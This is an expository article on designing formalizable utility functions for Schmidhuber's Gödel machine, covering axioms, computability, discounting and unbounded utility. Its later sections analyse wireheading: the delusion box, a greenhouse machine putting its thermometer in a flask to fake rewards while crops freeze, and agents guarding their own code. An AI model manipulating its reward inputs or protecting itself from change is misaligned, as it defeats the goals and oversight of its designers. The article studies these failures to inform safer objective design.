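# Formalizable utility functions in self-improving programs that must prove their rewrites useful

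## The self-rewriting program and the axioms it starts with

A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003). He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to their own provability. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

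A rewrite is useful if it leads to a higher value of the utility function, u, than leaving the program alone. The designer supplies u, which assigns a number to each state of the machine and its environment. Since the machine has to prove that a rewrite is useful, u must be a formula in the same formal language as the axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code and the world around it, which is harder to achieve than it sounds.

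### Formulas, proofs and programs

A *formula* is a string of symbols that obeys the grammar of a formal language, such as "door(5) = open", meaning that a certain door is open at time step 5. An *axiom* is a formula that the system accepts without proof. Rules of inference produce new formulas from old ones. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, takes P and "if P then Q" and produces Q. A *proof* is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. For example, if "door(5) = open" and "if door(5) = open, then alarm(6) = on" are axioms, then those two formulas followed by "alarm(6) = on" form a three-line proof.

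Language, axioms and rules together form an axiom system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a mechanical procedure must also be able to decide whether a given formula is an axiom and whether a given step obeys the rules. A computer can therefore routinely check a finished proof, though finding one can take arbitrarily long.

An axiom system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Adding "door(5) ≠ open" to the example would make it inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including ones unrelated to the door, so a Gödel machine with inconsistent axioms could prove any rewrite useful, even one that wipes its memory.

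*Soundness* is a stronger condition than consistency. A system is sound if all its theorems are true of what they describe. If the real door is shut at step 5, the original pair of axioms is still consistent, since neither contradicts the other, but it is not sound. Finding the error requires looking at the door, because inspecting the symbols won't reveal it.

A function is *computable* if some program always halts with the right value. Adding two whole numbers, for example, is computable. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can compute the function that gives 1 for every program that eventually halts and 0 for every program that runs forever, although a formula can define that function exactly.

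### The parts of the machine

The machine's life consists of discrete cycles t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to a lifetime T that the designer may or may not know in advance. Everything inside the machine at cycle t forms one string of bits, the state s(t). On an ordinary processor the string covers the contents of storage, the registers and the instruction pointer (the number that marks which instruction comes next). Everything outside is the environment state Env(t), about which the machine may have very little information. In each cycle the hardware carries out one elementary operation:

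s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1))

F is the hardware's fixed transition function. The environment also changes, partly in response to the machine's outputs, and may have far more computing resources than the machine.

Schmidhuber names certain parts of s. The variable *time* holds the cycle count and *x* the current input; only the hardware and the environment can write to these. The variable *y* holds the output, perhaps a control signal for a robot, and *p* holds the software. The initial software, p(1), divides the processor's time between an initial problem solver, e(1), and a *proof searcher*. The problem solver turns inputs into outputs by any method the designer has available, good or bad. The proof searcher systematically runs small programs that output proofs. These programs can read p(1) and the inputs but can write only to a scratch area and a few special variables.

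One of those variables is *switchprog*, which holds a candidate program that would carry out a rewrite. For each candidate, the machine decides only whether to flip a single bit from 0 to 1. It flips the bit when it proves the target theorem, which is that running switchprog at a given time yields more utility than leaving the program as it is. The search then ends and control passes irrevocably to switchprog, which may overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and u itself. It can change any part of s except those that belong to the hardware or the environment, such as the clock and the input.

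In Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, a lecture for lay readers, Schmidhuber explains that any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine once it loads the right software, and that it has no more computational power than a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

### The six kinds of axiom

The software p(1) contains an axiom system, A, and every proof starts from it. Schmidhuber divides its axioms into six kinds.

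- Hardware axioms describe how the parts of s, other than the inputs, change from one cycle to the next, so that a proof can follow a program step by step. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, gives an example for a processor that keeps its instruction pointer in the first 64 bits of s. If those bits encode the number n at cycle t, and bit 65 is 0 (no jump to another address), then they encode n + 1 at cycle t + 1, as long as there is no overflow.
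- Reward axioms put numbers on events: the cost of each hardware instruction, the physical cost of an output, the reward or punishment that an input carries. In one example the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits read "11". Further axioms of this kind fix how rewards and costs add up over a lifetime.
- Environment axioms restrict how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. A weak one might state only that the responses follow some computable probability distribution, without specifying which. At the other extreme, the axioms describe a world that evolves in a completely predictable way.
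- Uncertainty axioms are the textbook axioms of arithmetic, calculus, probability theory and statistics, together with rules for handling strings of bits. They contain nothing about this particular machine. Proofs need them to get from the environment axioms to a bound on, say, expected reward or expected remaining life.
- Initial state axioms record what s(1) was, or parts of it: "bits 7 to 9 of s(1) are 010". Combined with the hardware axioms, they allow a proof to predict what the software will do. The designer may leave gaps here, because many theorems about the machine's behaviour do not depend on every bit.
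- Utility axioms define u.

A typical u is the expected sum of all rewards still to come:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + r(time+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at cycle t, and E_μ is the expected value under μ, the probability distribution that governs the environment, given the current state of the machine and environment. The sum runs to the end of the machine's life, so if an action lengthens that life, the rewards from the extra cycles count toward the action's value. Because the reward axioms can deduct reward for every instruction, u can also account for the computation used by the proof search. The designer could instead choose another utility function, such as the worst-case reward or reward per unit of time.

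Writing an objective means writing reward axioms as well as utility axioms. The formula above specifies almost nothing about the machine's purpose and would serve equally well for a vacuum cleaner or a chess program. That purpose depends on the value the reward axioms assign to each input.

### How a program can contain its own description

The initial state axioms appear to lead to a regress. They are part of the program and they describe the program, so they would have to contain a description of themselves, which would contain another description, without end. A literal listing could indeed never be complete. Schmidhuber disposes of the worry in a short note: some software can include a program that prints the software. An instruction in English can do the same trick:

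Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with exactly the line above. The phrase occurs once as an instruction and once as the text the instruction acts on. The quoted copy does not need another copy inside it, because the copying happens when someone carries out the instruction. Self-printing programs like this can be written in every general-purpose programming language. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that a programmer can always give a program access to its own full text.

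The Gödel machine's axiom system therefore holds information on how to *reconstruct* s(1), and the proof searcher generates a line such as "bits 7 to 9 of s(1) are 010" when a proof requires it. The hardware description raises no extra difficulty because it is also a finite text. *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), a survey of the history and prospects of AI, again describes the original software as including axioms about itself "without circularity".

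A complete self-description is therefore easy to provide. The program's text and the rules of the hardware together determine what the program will do with any given inputs, but Turing's result on halting rules out a general method for proving claims about its whole future.

### Where the design came from

The first version of *Gödel Machines* dates from September 2003, and Schmidhuber restated the design in several later papers, including one from 2009. The 2009 paper keeps the same six kinds of axiom but treats μ differently. In the 2003 text, μ is a prior distribution that the environment axioms encode. In the 2009 paper, μ may be unknown, and the axioms state only that it belongs to a set M of possible distributions, which reflects whatever the designer knows about the world.

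The design most similar to the machine came from the same institute three years earlier. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, defined an agent, later named AIXI, that chooses its actions by averaging over all computable environments, with more weight on those that short programs can generate. No program can compute AIXI's choices, so Hutter added a bounded version, AIXI(t,l), which considers only programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps per cycle.

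AIXI(t,l) also relies on proofs. Before the agent interacts with the world, a fixed routine searches all proofs up to a set length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward, whatever the environment does. In each later cycle, the agent runs all of these programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. The time per cycle grows as t · 2^l. For 100-bit programs, 2^l is about 10^30.

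The main difference is that a Gödel machine can reduce such waste. Its proof searcher is ordinary software inside p, and the machine may replace it as soon as it has proved the replacement useful. The proof search in AIXI(t,l) is hardwired, so no discovery the agent makes can speed it up. The same holds for Hutter's related method for well-defined problems such as factorizing a number, published in 2002 as *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. According to Schmidhuber, the constant slowdowns in these two systems are typically far greater than a factor of 10^1000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's fuller account of AIXI, lists the blind exhaustive search for proofs among the ways the method is inferior to human thinking.

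Schmidhuber offers AIXI(t,l) as a possible e(1), a starting policy for the machine to discard when it proves that something else is better. Schmidhuber's 2009 paper gives a toy example in which the best thing to do is to press a lever over and over, and the axioms are simple enough to make this easy to prove. A short proof then shows that it is useful to interrupt AIXI(t,l)'s enormous set-up phase, which yields no reward, and start pressing. For realistic tasks, Schmidhuber claims only that nothing in principle prevents a Gödel machine from proving and exploiting drastic speed-ups, not that it will find them.

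AIXI(t,l) has a built-in objective, expected reward, and a built-in assumption that the environment follows an enumerable distribution, which is roughly one that a program can approximate ever more closely from below. A Gödel machine does not need this assumption, and its objective can be worst-case reward or any other formalizable u. However, its designer has to write the objective and the environment axioms, and can get them wrong.

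### Three demands on an objective

A usable objective must meet three requirements, and the axioms can fail any of them. The objective must be *expressible*, meaning that some formula in the language of A defines it. Comparisons of its value must be *provable*; as Schmidhuber notes, A has to be strong enough to permit proofs of target theorems. And the axioms must be *true* of the real machine and the real world. An objective counts as formalizable if it is expressible and comes with axioms from which something about its values follows. This is weaker than the second requirement, because what follows may not include the comparison needed to justify a rewrite, and it does not require the axioms to be true.

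A computer that controls a greenhouse heater might have as its utility u the expected number of remaining cycles in which the air is between 18 and 22 degrees. If the language has a symbol Temp(t) for the temperature at cycle t, then u can be written as one short formula. But if Temp appears nowhere else in the axioms, no proof can connect a change in the program to a change in the temperature. The machine then never replaces its initial software, even if that software is bad and the improvement would be obvious to a gardener.

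The designer notices and adds environment axioms stating that the air warms by a tenth of a degree in every cycle when the output is 1 and cools by a tenth in every other cycle. The machine can now prove rewrites useful. But an electrician has connected the output to the ventilation fan instead of the heater. The axioms are still consistent and u is unchanged, so the machine finds a valid proof that a certain rewrite will keep the tomatoes warm. It installs the rewrite and switches on the fan on the next cold night.

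## Deciding whether an objective can be written as a formula

The greenhouse objective fitted into one short formula because a temperature range is already a mathematical statement. Objectives such as "be helpful" do not come in that form. A designer can test any candidate in three steps:

1. Write the objective as a formula that uses only symbols from the language of A.
2. Check that the formula picks out exactly one real number for every state of the machine and its environment.
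3. Derive something about those numbers from the axioms, for instance that one state has a higher value than another.

An objective that passes steps 1 and 2 is expressible, and one that passes all three is formalizable. No step requires a program that calculates the objective's value. Schmidhuber points out that a proof that a rewrite is useful only has to show that utility is higher with the rewrite than without it, and it can often do so without calculating either value. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the tiny fraction of the program's lifetime needed to install the rewrite.

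### Expected reward from now on

Schmidhuber's standard objective, equation (1) in his paper, is the expected sum of all rewards still to come, which he calls a "value to go". It passes step 1 easily. Textbooks on decision theory usually start with a function that ranks complete outcomes, then take its expected value. Because u counts only future rewards, equation (1) does not rank complete outcomes. A machine that has collected 900 points and expects 10 more has a lower u than a machine that has collected nothing and expects 11. This does not affect the machine's choice between a rewrite and carrying on as before, because both options share the same past. But u cannot be used to compare completed lifetimes, since in the last cycle it equals the last reward alone.

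The state s includes the software, so calculating u exactly would mean predicting everything the software will do later, including its later rewrites.

The choice between expected total reward, worst-case reward and reward per cycle matters, as a comparison of three made-up programs shows.

| Program | Expected total | Worst total | Expected reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: earns 3 per cycle for 100 cycles, then the battery dies | 300 | 300 | 3 |
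| B: earns 1 per cycle for 1,000 cycles | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| C: lives 1,000 cycles and earns either 2.5 per cycle or nothing, with equal chances | 1,250 | 0 | 1.25 |

C scores best under Equation (1), B under the worst case, and A under reward per cycle. All three objectives are equally easy to write down. A designer who picks reward per cycle because it sounds efficient gives the machine an incentive to shut down after a period of high reward.

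### Four grades of objective

The easiest objectives to write as formulas are computable ones, such as the reward collected so far, which the machine can track with a running total. But this total is useless as an objective because no rewrite can raise it. The target theorem compares two futures that branch at the same cycle, and the reward collected before that cycle is the same in both. The designer would have to choose a total that rewrites can still influence, such as the reward collected by cycle 1,000,000.

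Other objectives are expressible but not computable. Suppose the machine prints a program q, and u is 1 if q never halts and 0 if it does. The condition for u = 1 can be written as the short formula "for every n, q is still running after n steps". Running q for n steps checks the condition for any single n, but Turing's result on halting implies that no program can compute u for every q. For one fixed q, u is a constant, and a trivial program can print that constant even if nobody knows which one it is.

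The axioms are still enough to decide many cases. If q is a single instruction that jumps back to itself, a short proof shows that it never halts. The machine can therefore prove that printing this q is better than printing a program that stops after ten steps, so the objective is formalizable.

A harder objective to formalize gives the machine one point for each true sentence of arithmetic it prints. A sentence of arithmetic is a statement about whole numbers built from addition, multiplication, equality and logical words such as "not" and "for every", for example "there is no largest prime". No formula in the language of arithmetic defines this objective, because a theorem published by the logician Alfred Tarski in 1933 shows that no such formula can separate the true sentences of arithmetic from the false ones.

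The proof starts by giving every sentence a code number. Suppose that some formula True(n) held exactly when n is the code of a true sentence. The trick that lets a program print its own source code also lets us construct a sentence L equivalent to "True does not hold of the code of L". True is then wrong about L in either case, because it fails to hold of L's code if L is true and holds of it if L is false. This contradicts the assumption, so the formula True cannot exist.

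Set theory can define arithmetical truth by treating the collection of all whole numbers as a single object and defining truth about it step by step, from simple sentences to complicated ones. It cannot define truth for its own sentences, because Tarski's argument applies there too. Whether an objective is expressible therefore depends on the language of A. A designer who wants to reward true arithmetic can adopt a richer language, but then has to rely on the consistency of stronger axioms. A less demanding option is to award a point for each sentence that the machine prints together with a proof of it from A. This objective is computable, since checking a proof is mechanical, but it differs from rewarding truth because true sentences that A cannot prove would earn no points.

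"Human wellbeing," by contrast, isn't yet precise enough for anyone to ask whether a formula for it exists. Someone would first have to decide which humans count, over what period, and how much of one person's pain another person's pleasure would outweigh. Answering such questions one at a time may not produce a function either. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) points to several impossibility theorems in ethics, which arise when someone has to pursue several goals that do not reduce to each other. Such a theorem shows that no ranking satisfies every one of a set of conditions that each look reasonable, so the designer has to decide which condition to give up.

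The designer could replace wellbeing with the average score on a questionnaire. That score has a computable formula, but it measures questionnaire answers rather than wellbeing. It still passes the three-step test, because the test checks only whether a function is well defined, not whether it is the right one.

### Most functions have no formula

A formula is a finite string over a finite alphabet, so one could list all formulas in order of length. But no list can contain every function, even if the functions only map whole numbers to 0 or 1. For any list f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, the function g(n) = 1 − f_n(n) differs from f₁ at input 1, from f₂ at input 2, and so on, so it is not on the list. There are therefore more functions than formulas, and most functions have no formula.

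Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz (2011), in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*, discuss the version of this argument for real numbers, which they call the math-tea argument. They accept it for any fixed structure and countable language, but it fails when definitions may refer to the entire universe of sets. Counting the definable objects requires matching each object with its definition, which requires a definition of truth for set theory, and Tarski's theorem rules that out. They show that if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, then it has models (structures in which all the axioms hold) where every real number and every function on the real numbers has a definition. *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension* (2022) concludes that nobody can carry out the math-tea argument as an ordinary proof in ZFC, because its conclusion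 would then have to hold in those models too.

This exception hardly affects a Gödel machine, as long as its objective concerns bit strings, cycles and rewards, which form a fixed structure. Memory is a more practical constraint. A machine with k bits of state has 2^k possible states, and there are 2^(2^k) ways to label each state good or bad. Every labelling has a formula, since a formula can list the good states. But more than 999 in 1,000 labellings need a formula of at least 2^k − 10 bits. For k = 64, that is more than two billion gigabytes, far more than the machine's eight bytes of state can hold.

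However, nearly all of these functions are patternless lists of values that nobody would want as an objective. If a person can state an objective exactly, it already has a finite description, and the remaining task is to find a language for A that can express it. The counting argument therefore gives little reason to think that a desirable objective has no formula.

### When the formula fails to define a number

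With a fixed finite lifetime and bounded rewards, equation (1) always has a value. If the machine may run forever, a program that earns 1 per cycle and a program that earns 2 per cycle both have an infinite total. Neither total is greater, so the machine cannot prove that switching from one program to the other is useful. If the rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and has no limit.

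The expected total reward can be infinite even if the machine is certain to stop eventually. Suppose the machine completes cycle t with probability 2^(−t) and then receives a reward of 2^t. Each cycle adds exactly 1 to the expected total, so the sum is infinite. The average reward per cycle may not converge either. If a machine earns 1 for one cycle, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight and so on, its average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

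The usual remedy is discounting. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which extends AIXI to objectives other than reward, state the standard condition. The reward in cycle t is multiplied by a weight γ_t ≥ 0, and the weights must have a finite sum:

γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …, where γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + … < ∞

With weights 0.99, 0.99², 0.99³ and so on, earning 1 per cycle forever is worth 99 and earning 2 per cycle is worth 198, so the comparison works again. The rewards must still be bounded, since rewards that double every cycle would grow faster than the weights shrink, making the total infinite. The weights also make the machine short-sighted. A reward 1,000 cycles away counts for about 1/23,000 as much as it would without discounting, and a processor that runs a billion cycles per second completes 1,000 cycles in a millionth of a second. A discount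 rate that suits the turns of a board game would therefore, if applied to each processor cycle, make the machine give almost no weight to anything more than a millionth of a second away.

Sometimes every history has a well-defined utility but there is no best way to act. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent receives a single reward the first time it takes a certain action, equal to 1 − 1/t if it acts in cycle t. The reward is 0.9 in cycle 10 and 0.99 in cycle 100. Waiting one more cycle before acting always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

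Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is *continuous*, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Discounted reward is continuous because later rewards matter less and less. With weights of 2^(−t) and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after cycle 10 can change the total by at most 1/1024. The waiting game is not continuous, because an agent that has waited a million cycles can still end up with a utility of almost 1 or of 0. A Gödel machine can still use such an objective, since it only compares a rewrite with continuing to run its current code, but no program it could switch to would be optimal.

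The formula also has to cover lives that end. In equation (1), cycles after the machine's death add nothing, so if all rewards are negative, dying early raises u. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards. Suppose a machine loses 1 point per cycle. A life of 100 cycles is worth −100 and a life of 10 cycles is worth −10. Adding 2 points to every reward makes these values 100 and 10, which reverses the ranking. When all lives have the same length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking.

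The missing cycles don't have to count as zero. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite number of cycles, and Wyeth and Hutter ask whether this means that the agent dies or only that the hypothesis doesn't predict what happens next. In one of their examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^(−t). If the end means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3.

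If it means ignorance, the agent can assume the worst continuation the possible rewards allow. The worst reward here is 1 per cycle, not 0, so the value of always choosing action 2 rises to 4/3 and it becomes the better policy. If the hypothesis was right about the agent's death, this seemingly cautious rule leads the agent to risk dying.

### Unbounded utility and universal priors

The expected utility may not exist even if every history has a finite utility. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that gives some positive probability to every computable environment, as AIXI does, and whose utility depends on the infinite sequence of its perceptions. The utility counts as computable if programs can calculate upper and lower bounds on it from the beginning of the sequence, and these bounds converge to the true value as more of the sequence is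 used. The paper proves that if the utility is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined.

The proof relies on short programs that print enormous numbers. For any number m, a search will eventually find a string of perceptions that guarantees a utility above m. An environment that feeds the agent this string regardless of its actions needs a program only slightly longer than the one that prints m. Under a typical prior of this kind, each extra bit of program halves the probability, so an environment with a 1,000-bit program has a probability of about 10^(−301). But a program of that length can print 10^(10^100).

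The probabilities shrink no faster than some computable rate, and the largest numbers that short programs can print exceed every computable function infinitely often. So infinitely many environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility. Experience does not help the agent, because these environments can reproduce everything it has seen so far and differ only later.

An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), similarly showed that under such a prior, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

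de Blanc lists several ways out. The utility could depend on something other than perceptions, in which case his theorem no longer applies, though convergence is not guaranteed. The agent could consider fewer environments. The utility could be uncomputable: if it equals the length of the shortest program that generates the perceptions, it is unbounded but its expected value is finite. He suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function, for which convergence is certain.

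A comment in the LessWrong discussion *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* defends unbounded utility, provided extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. This is consistent with de Blanc's theorem, because a prior that includes every computable environment cannot meet that condition.

A Gödel machine need not have such a prior. Its environment axioms may allow only a few distributions, and its lifetime may be limited. If the machine can live for at most 2^64 cycles and earn at most 3 points in each, u never exceeds about 5.5 × 10^19. The expected value then exists under any prior, but it may still be a poor guide. A one-in-10^15 chance of the maximum adds about 55,000 points to the expected value, which could easily outweigh everything the machine is likely to earn.

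Unbounded losses cause as much trouble as unbounded gains. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) studies how the fitness of AI programs evolves. Even if the distribution of fitness settles on a single level, a small chance of one catastrophic program can make expected utility fall to minus infinity. The paper proves that expected utility converges when the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness.

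### Whether utility has to be computable

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) disputes the common assumption that an agent can only use a utility function it can calculate. This assumption is part of a view Demski calls reductive utility, in which a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and utility is a computable function of worlds.

In his counterexample, pressing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program could search a record of the days and return 10 when it finds a press. If there is no press, the program searches forever, because no finite part of the record rules out a later press. The utility function is therefore not computable, although the preference is easy to understand.

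Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* gives conditions under which preferences yield a computable utility function. The preferences must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory and be continuous, and an algorithm must be able to list every gamble strictly better or worse than a given simple one. The button preference doesn't meet these conditions because it isn't continuous. For almost a million days, pressing the button on day 1,000,000 looks the same as never pressing it, yet the two differ in value by 20.

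Demski's alternative, taken from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, assigns utilities directly to events, such as "no press in the first three days", and requires each event's utility to be the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the cases it divides into. The agent then never needs the utility of a whole world. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to never pressing, 1/4 to pressing on day 1, 1/8 to pressing on day 2, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0. After n days without a press, the probability of a later press is 1/(2^n + 1), so the expected utility is about −7.8 after three days and −9.98 after ten. These numbers are easy to calculate, even though the underlying function on worlds is not computable.

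A reviewer objects beneath the post that Demski chose a convenient distribution. Suppose instead that someone picks a program at random, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. A computer can calculate the probability of any finite record of presses. But the probability that the button is ever pressed equals the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions before researchers properly understand the computable case.

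Another commenter, zulupineapple, accepted Jeffrey's approach as reasonable but saw no case against ordinary utility functions, arguing that they are reasonable too. Demski later conceded that he had "set up a false dichotomy for illustration". He had wanted to argue separately that beliefs can be about events, that utilities can be about events, and that uncomputable utility seems less strange once they are.

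The reviewer's example refutes the idea that moving from worlds to events makes the computation easy in general. Demski's button still shows that a sensible preference can be uncomputable, but this is no obstacle for a Gödel machine. Its u is a function of states, as in the reductive view, but the machine can prove things about the formula without evaluating it. "There is a cycle t in which the button goes down" is a valid formula, and the machine may well be able to prove that a particular switchprog presses the button in cycle 500, yielding a utility of 10. It must also prove that keeping the existing program would be worse. If that program would eventually press the button, both options are worth 10 and the rewrite is not useful. To justify the rewrite, the machine must therefore prove a nonzero chance that neither its present program nor any rewrite that program might later make would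 ever press the button.

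## Making the objective refer to the world and not only to the inputs

An objective for heating a greenhouse can refer to the warm air or to the signal that reports warm air. Schmidhuber's sample reward axiom, which adds 3 points whenever two input bits read '11', refers to a signal. In full, it reads:

for all t₁ < t₂: if s₁₇:₁₈(t₂) = '11', then R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3

R(t₁, t₂) is the total reward between cycles t₁ and t₂, and s₁₇:₁₈ stands for bits 17 and 18 of the machine's state. The axiom is a fully formal statement about those two bits.

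Schmidhuber also assumes that only external inputs can change these bits, which prevents a program from writing '11' into its own memory. But the machine may still be able to change those inputs. Suppose a thermometer sends '11' whenever it reads between 18 and 22 degrees, and the machine controls a robot arm as well as the heater. On cold nights the heater keeps the air in range for 80 of every 100 cycles, which earns 240 points at 3 points per cycle. The arm could instead spend 5 cycles putting the thermometer into a flask of lukewarm water and earn 285 points over the other 95. If the environment axioms describe the arm and the flask correctly, the machine can prove that switching to the flask is useful, and it will switch even though the tomatoes then freeze.

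This objective meets all three requirements: it can be expressed, the comparison can be proved, and, unlike in the earlier case of the miswired fan, the axioms are true. But the objective does not refer to tomatoes, so a better proof searcher would only find the flask sooner.

Schmidhuber's utility function u takes both s and Env as arguments, so the designer can define it in terms of anything outside the machine for which the language of A has a symbol, not only reward signals. The standard objective, equation (1), doesn't use this freedom, because it sums r(t), which he defines as a reward *input* encoded in s(t).

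### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem for agents modelled on AIXI. It divides the agent's surroundings into an inner environment and a *delusion box*, a mechanism between the inner environment and the agent's sensors. In each cycle the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program d to the box. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). Initially d changes nothing. The box represents any way for the agent to manipulate its own inputs directly, such as the flask or reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward.

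Take an agent that maximizes a reward between 0 and 1. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P per cycle. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The threshold is 2/3 when r̄ = 0.5 and about 0.91 when r̄ = 0.9. An agent that already earns high rewards must therefore be more certain about the box, but it can gain that certainty by exploring.

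Giving an agent a goal instead of a reward does not help if the goal is a condition on its observations. In Ring and Orseau's version, each cycle of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If it takes 10 actions to reach the goal and 3 faked observations to appear to have reached it, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128. An agent that earns points for predicting its inputs programs the box to show something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little from faked observations. But its objective is to learn, so it is of limited use to someone who wants a task done, such as heating a greenhouse.

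Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can alter the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the reward agent's best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because the reward agent needs only its code to keep the box showing 1.

The paper presents most of these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs. According to a footnote, a Gödel machine would not prevent the agent from using the box. As the flask example shows, this is because the proof requirement blocks rewrites that fail to raise u, and using the box raises u.

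### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes to calculate utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the states of that model:

q₀ = the model q that maximizes P(h | q) · ρ(q)

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)

The candidate models are probabilistic programs, and the prior ρ(q) favours short ones, as AIXI's does. Each z is a possible history of the model's internal states. If the model gives a probability of 0.1 that the greenhouse air is in range, the utility is 0.1, whatever the thermometer shows. Because h includes the agent's actions, the model can account for the arm having put the thermometer in a flask, where its readings no longer reveal anything about the greenhouse air.

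One of Hibbard's two examples has a hidden bit that keeps its value for four steps, then the environment randomly draws a new one. The agent earns a point when its guess from the previous step matches the hidden bit. It normally sees this bit on a display, but a switch lets the agent show a bit of its own choice instead. With the switch off, the agent can predict three steps out of four and has to guess the other, so it averages 0.875 points per step. With the switch always on, it averages 0.5, so it leaves the switch off. If the points depended on the display instead of the hidden bit, the agent could show its own guess every time and average 1.

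In Hibbard's other example, three bits cycle through seven configurations, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent has to match one bit while seeing only the other two. Faking the visible bits would again make its estimates worse. The chance of a disturbance is essential because, as Hibbard notes, an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment has no further need for observations. Its utility function then gives it no reason to prefer real observations to fake ones.

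Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more general result for a related class of functions. Wireheading is another name for this kind of self-delusion, after rats that neglected eating to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire. An agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world and not on the delusion. But if its utility is the observed reward, a delusion that fixes the reward at 1 achieves the maximum in every state. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter, who wrote the paper, that his own functions are different in spirit from theirs.

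The main weakness of Hibbard's approach is that the designer has to write u before the model exists. The utility function is therefore at first only a specification, which the agent must match to some structure in its model. In the three-bit example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because there is exactly one such variable. The match would fail if there were none or two.

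Hibbard's more ambitious example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent would have to find John Smith and his health in a data structure that nobody has seen yet, perhaps with the help of his address and some photographs. The match may change as the agent keeps learning. Hibbard thinks people who design agents for the physical world will know enough about it to write specifications that work. An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot have a model-based utility function.

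Even a successful match can lead to harmful actions if the model is wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

In a Gödel machine, the matching procedure would have to be part of the formula for u. "The most probable model given h" can be written as a formula even though, as Hibbard notes, no known algorithm finds that model. Proving a rewrite useful is harder, because it would require proving facts about the models that will be most probable given future evidence, and about which of their parts will match the specification.

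The designer can avoid the matching problem by describing the world in the axioms from the start, as with the symbol Temp(t) in the original greenhouse objective. The table compares the three approaches when the air is at 5 degrees and the thermometer is in the flask.

| What the objective refers to | Score in this situation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input bits 17 and 18 | Full marks | The machine may control its inputs |
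| The air temperature in a learned model | Near zero, if the model includes the flask | The specification may match nothing, or the wrong thing |
| Temp(t), in a fixed description of the world | Zero | The description may be false |

A fixed description makes proofs easier, but the designer has to get it right before the machine has observed anything.

### Learning the objective from evidence

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, leaves the choice of utility function open. A value learner has a pool of possible utility functions U and a rule that gives each one a probability, depending on the history h. It values a complete history at

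Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

The designer doesn't have to know the right U, but must supply the pool and the rule P(U | h), which determines what counts as evidence.

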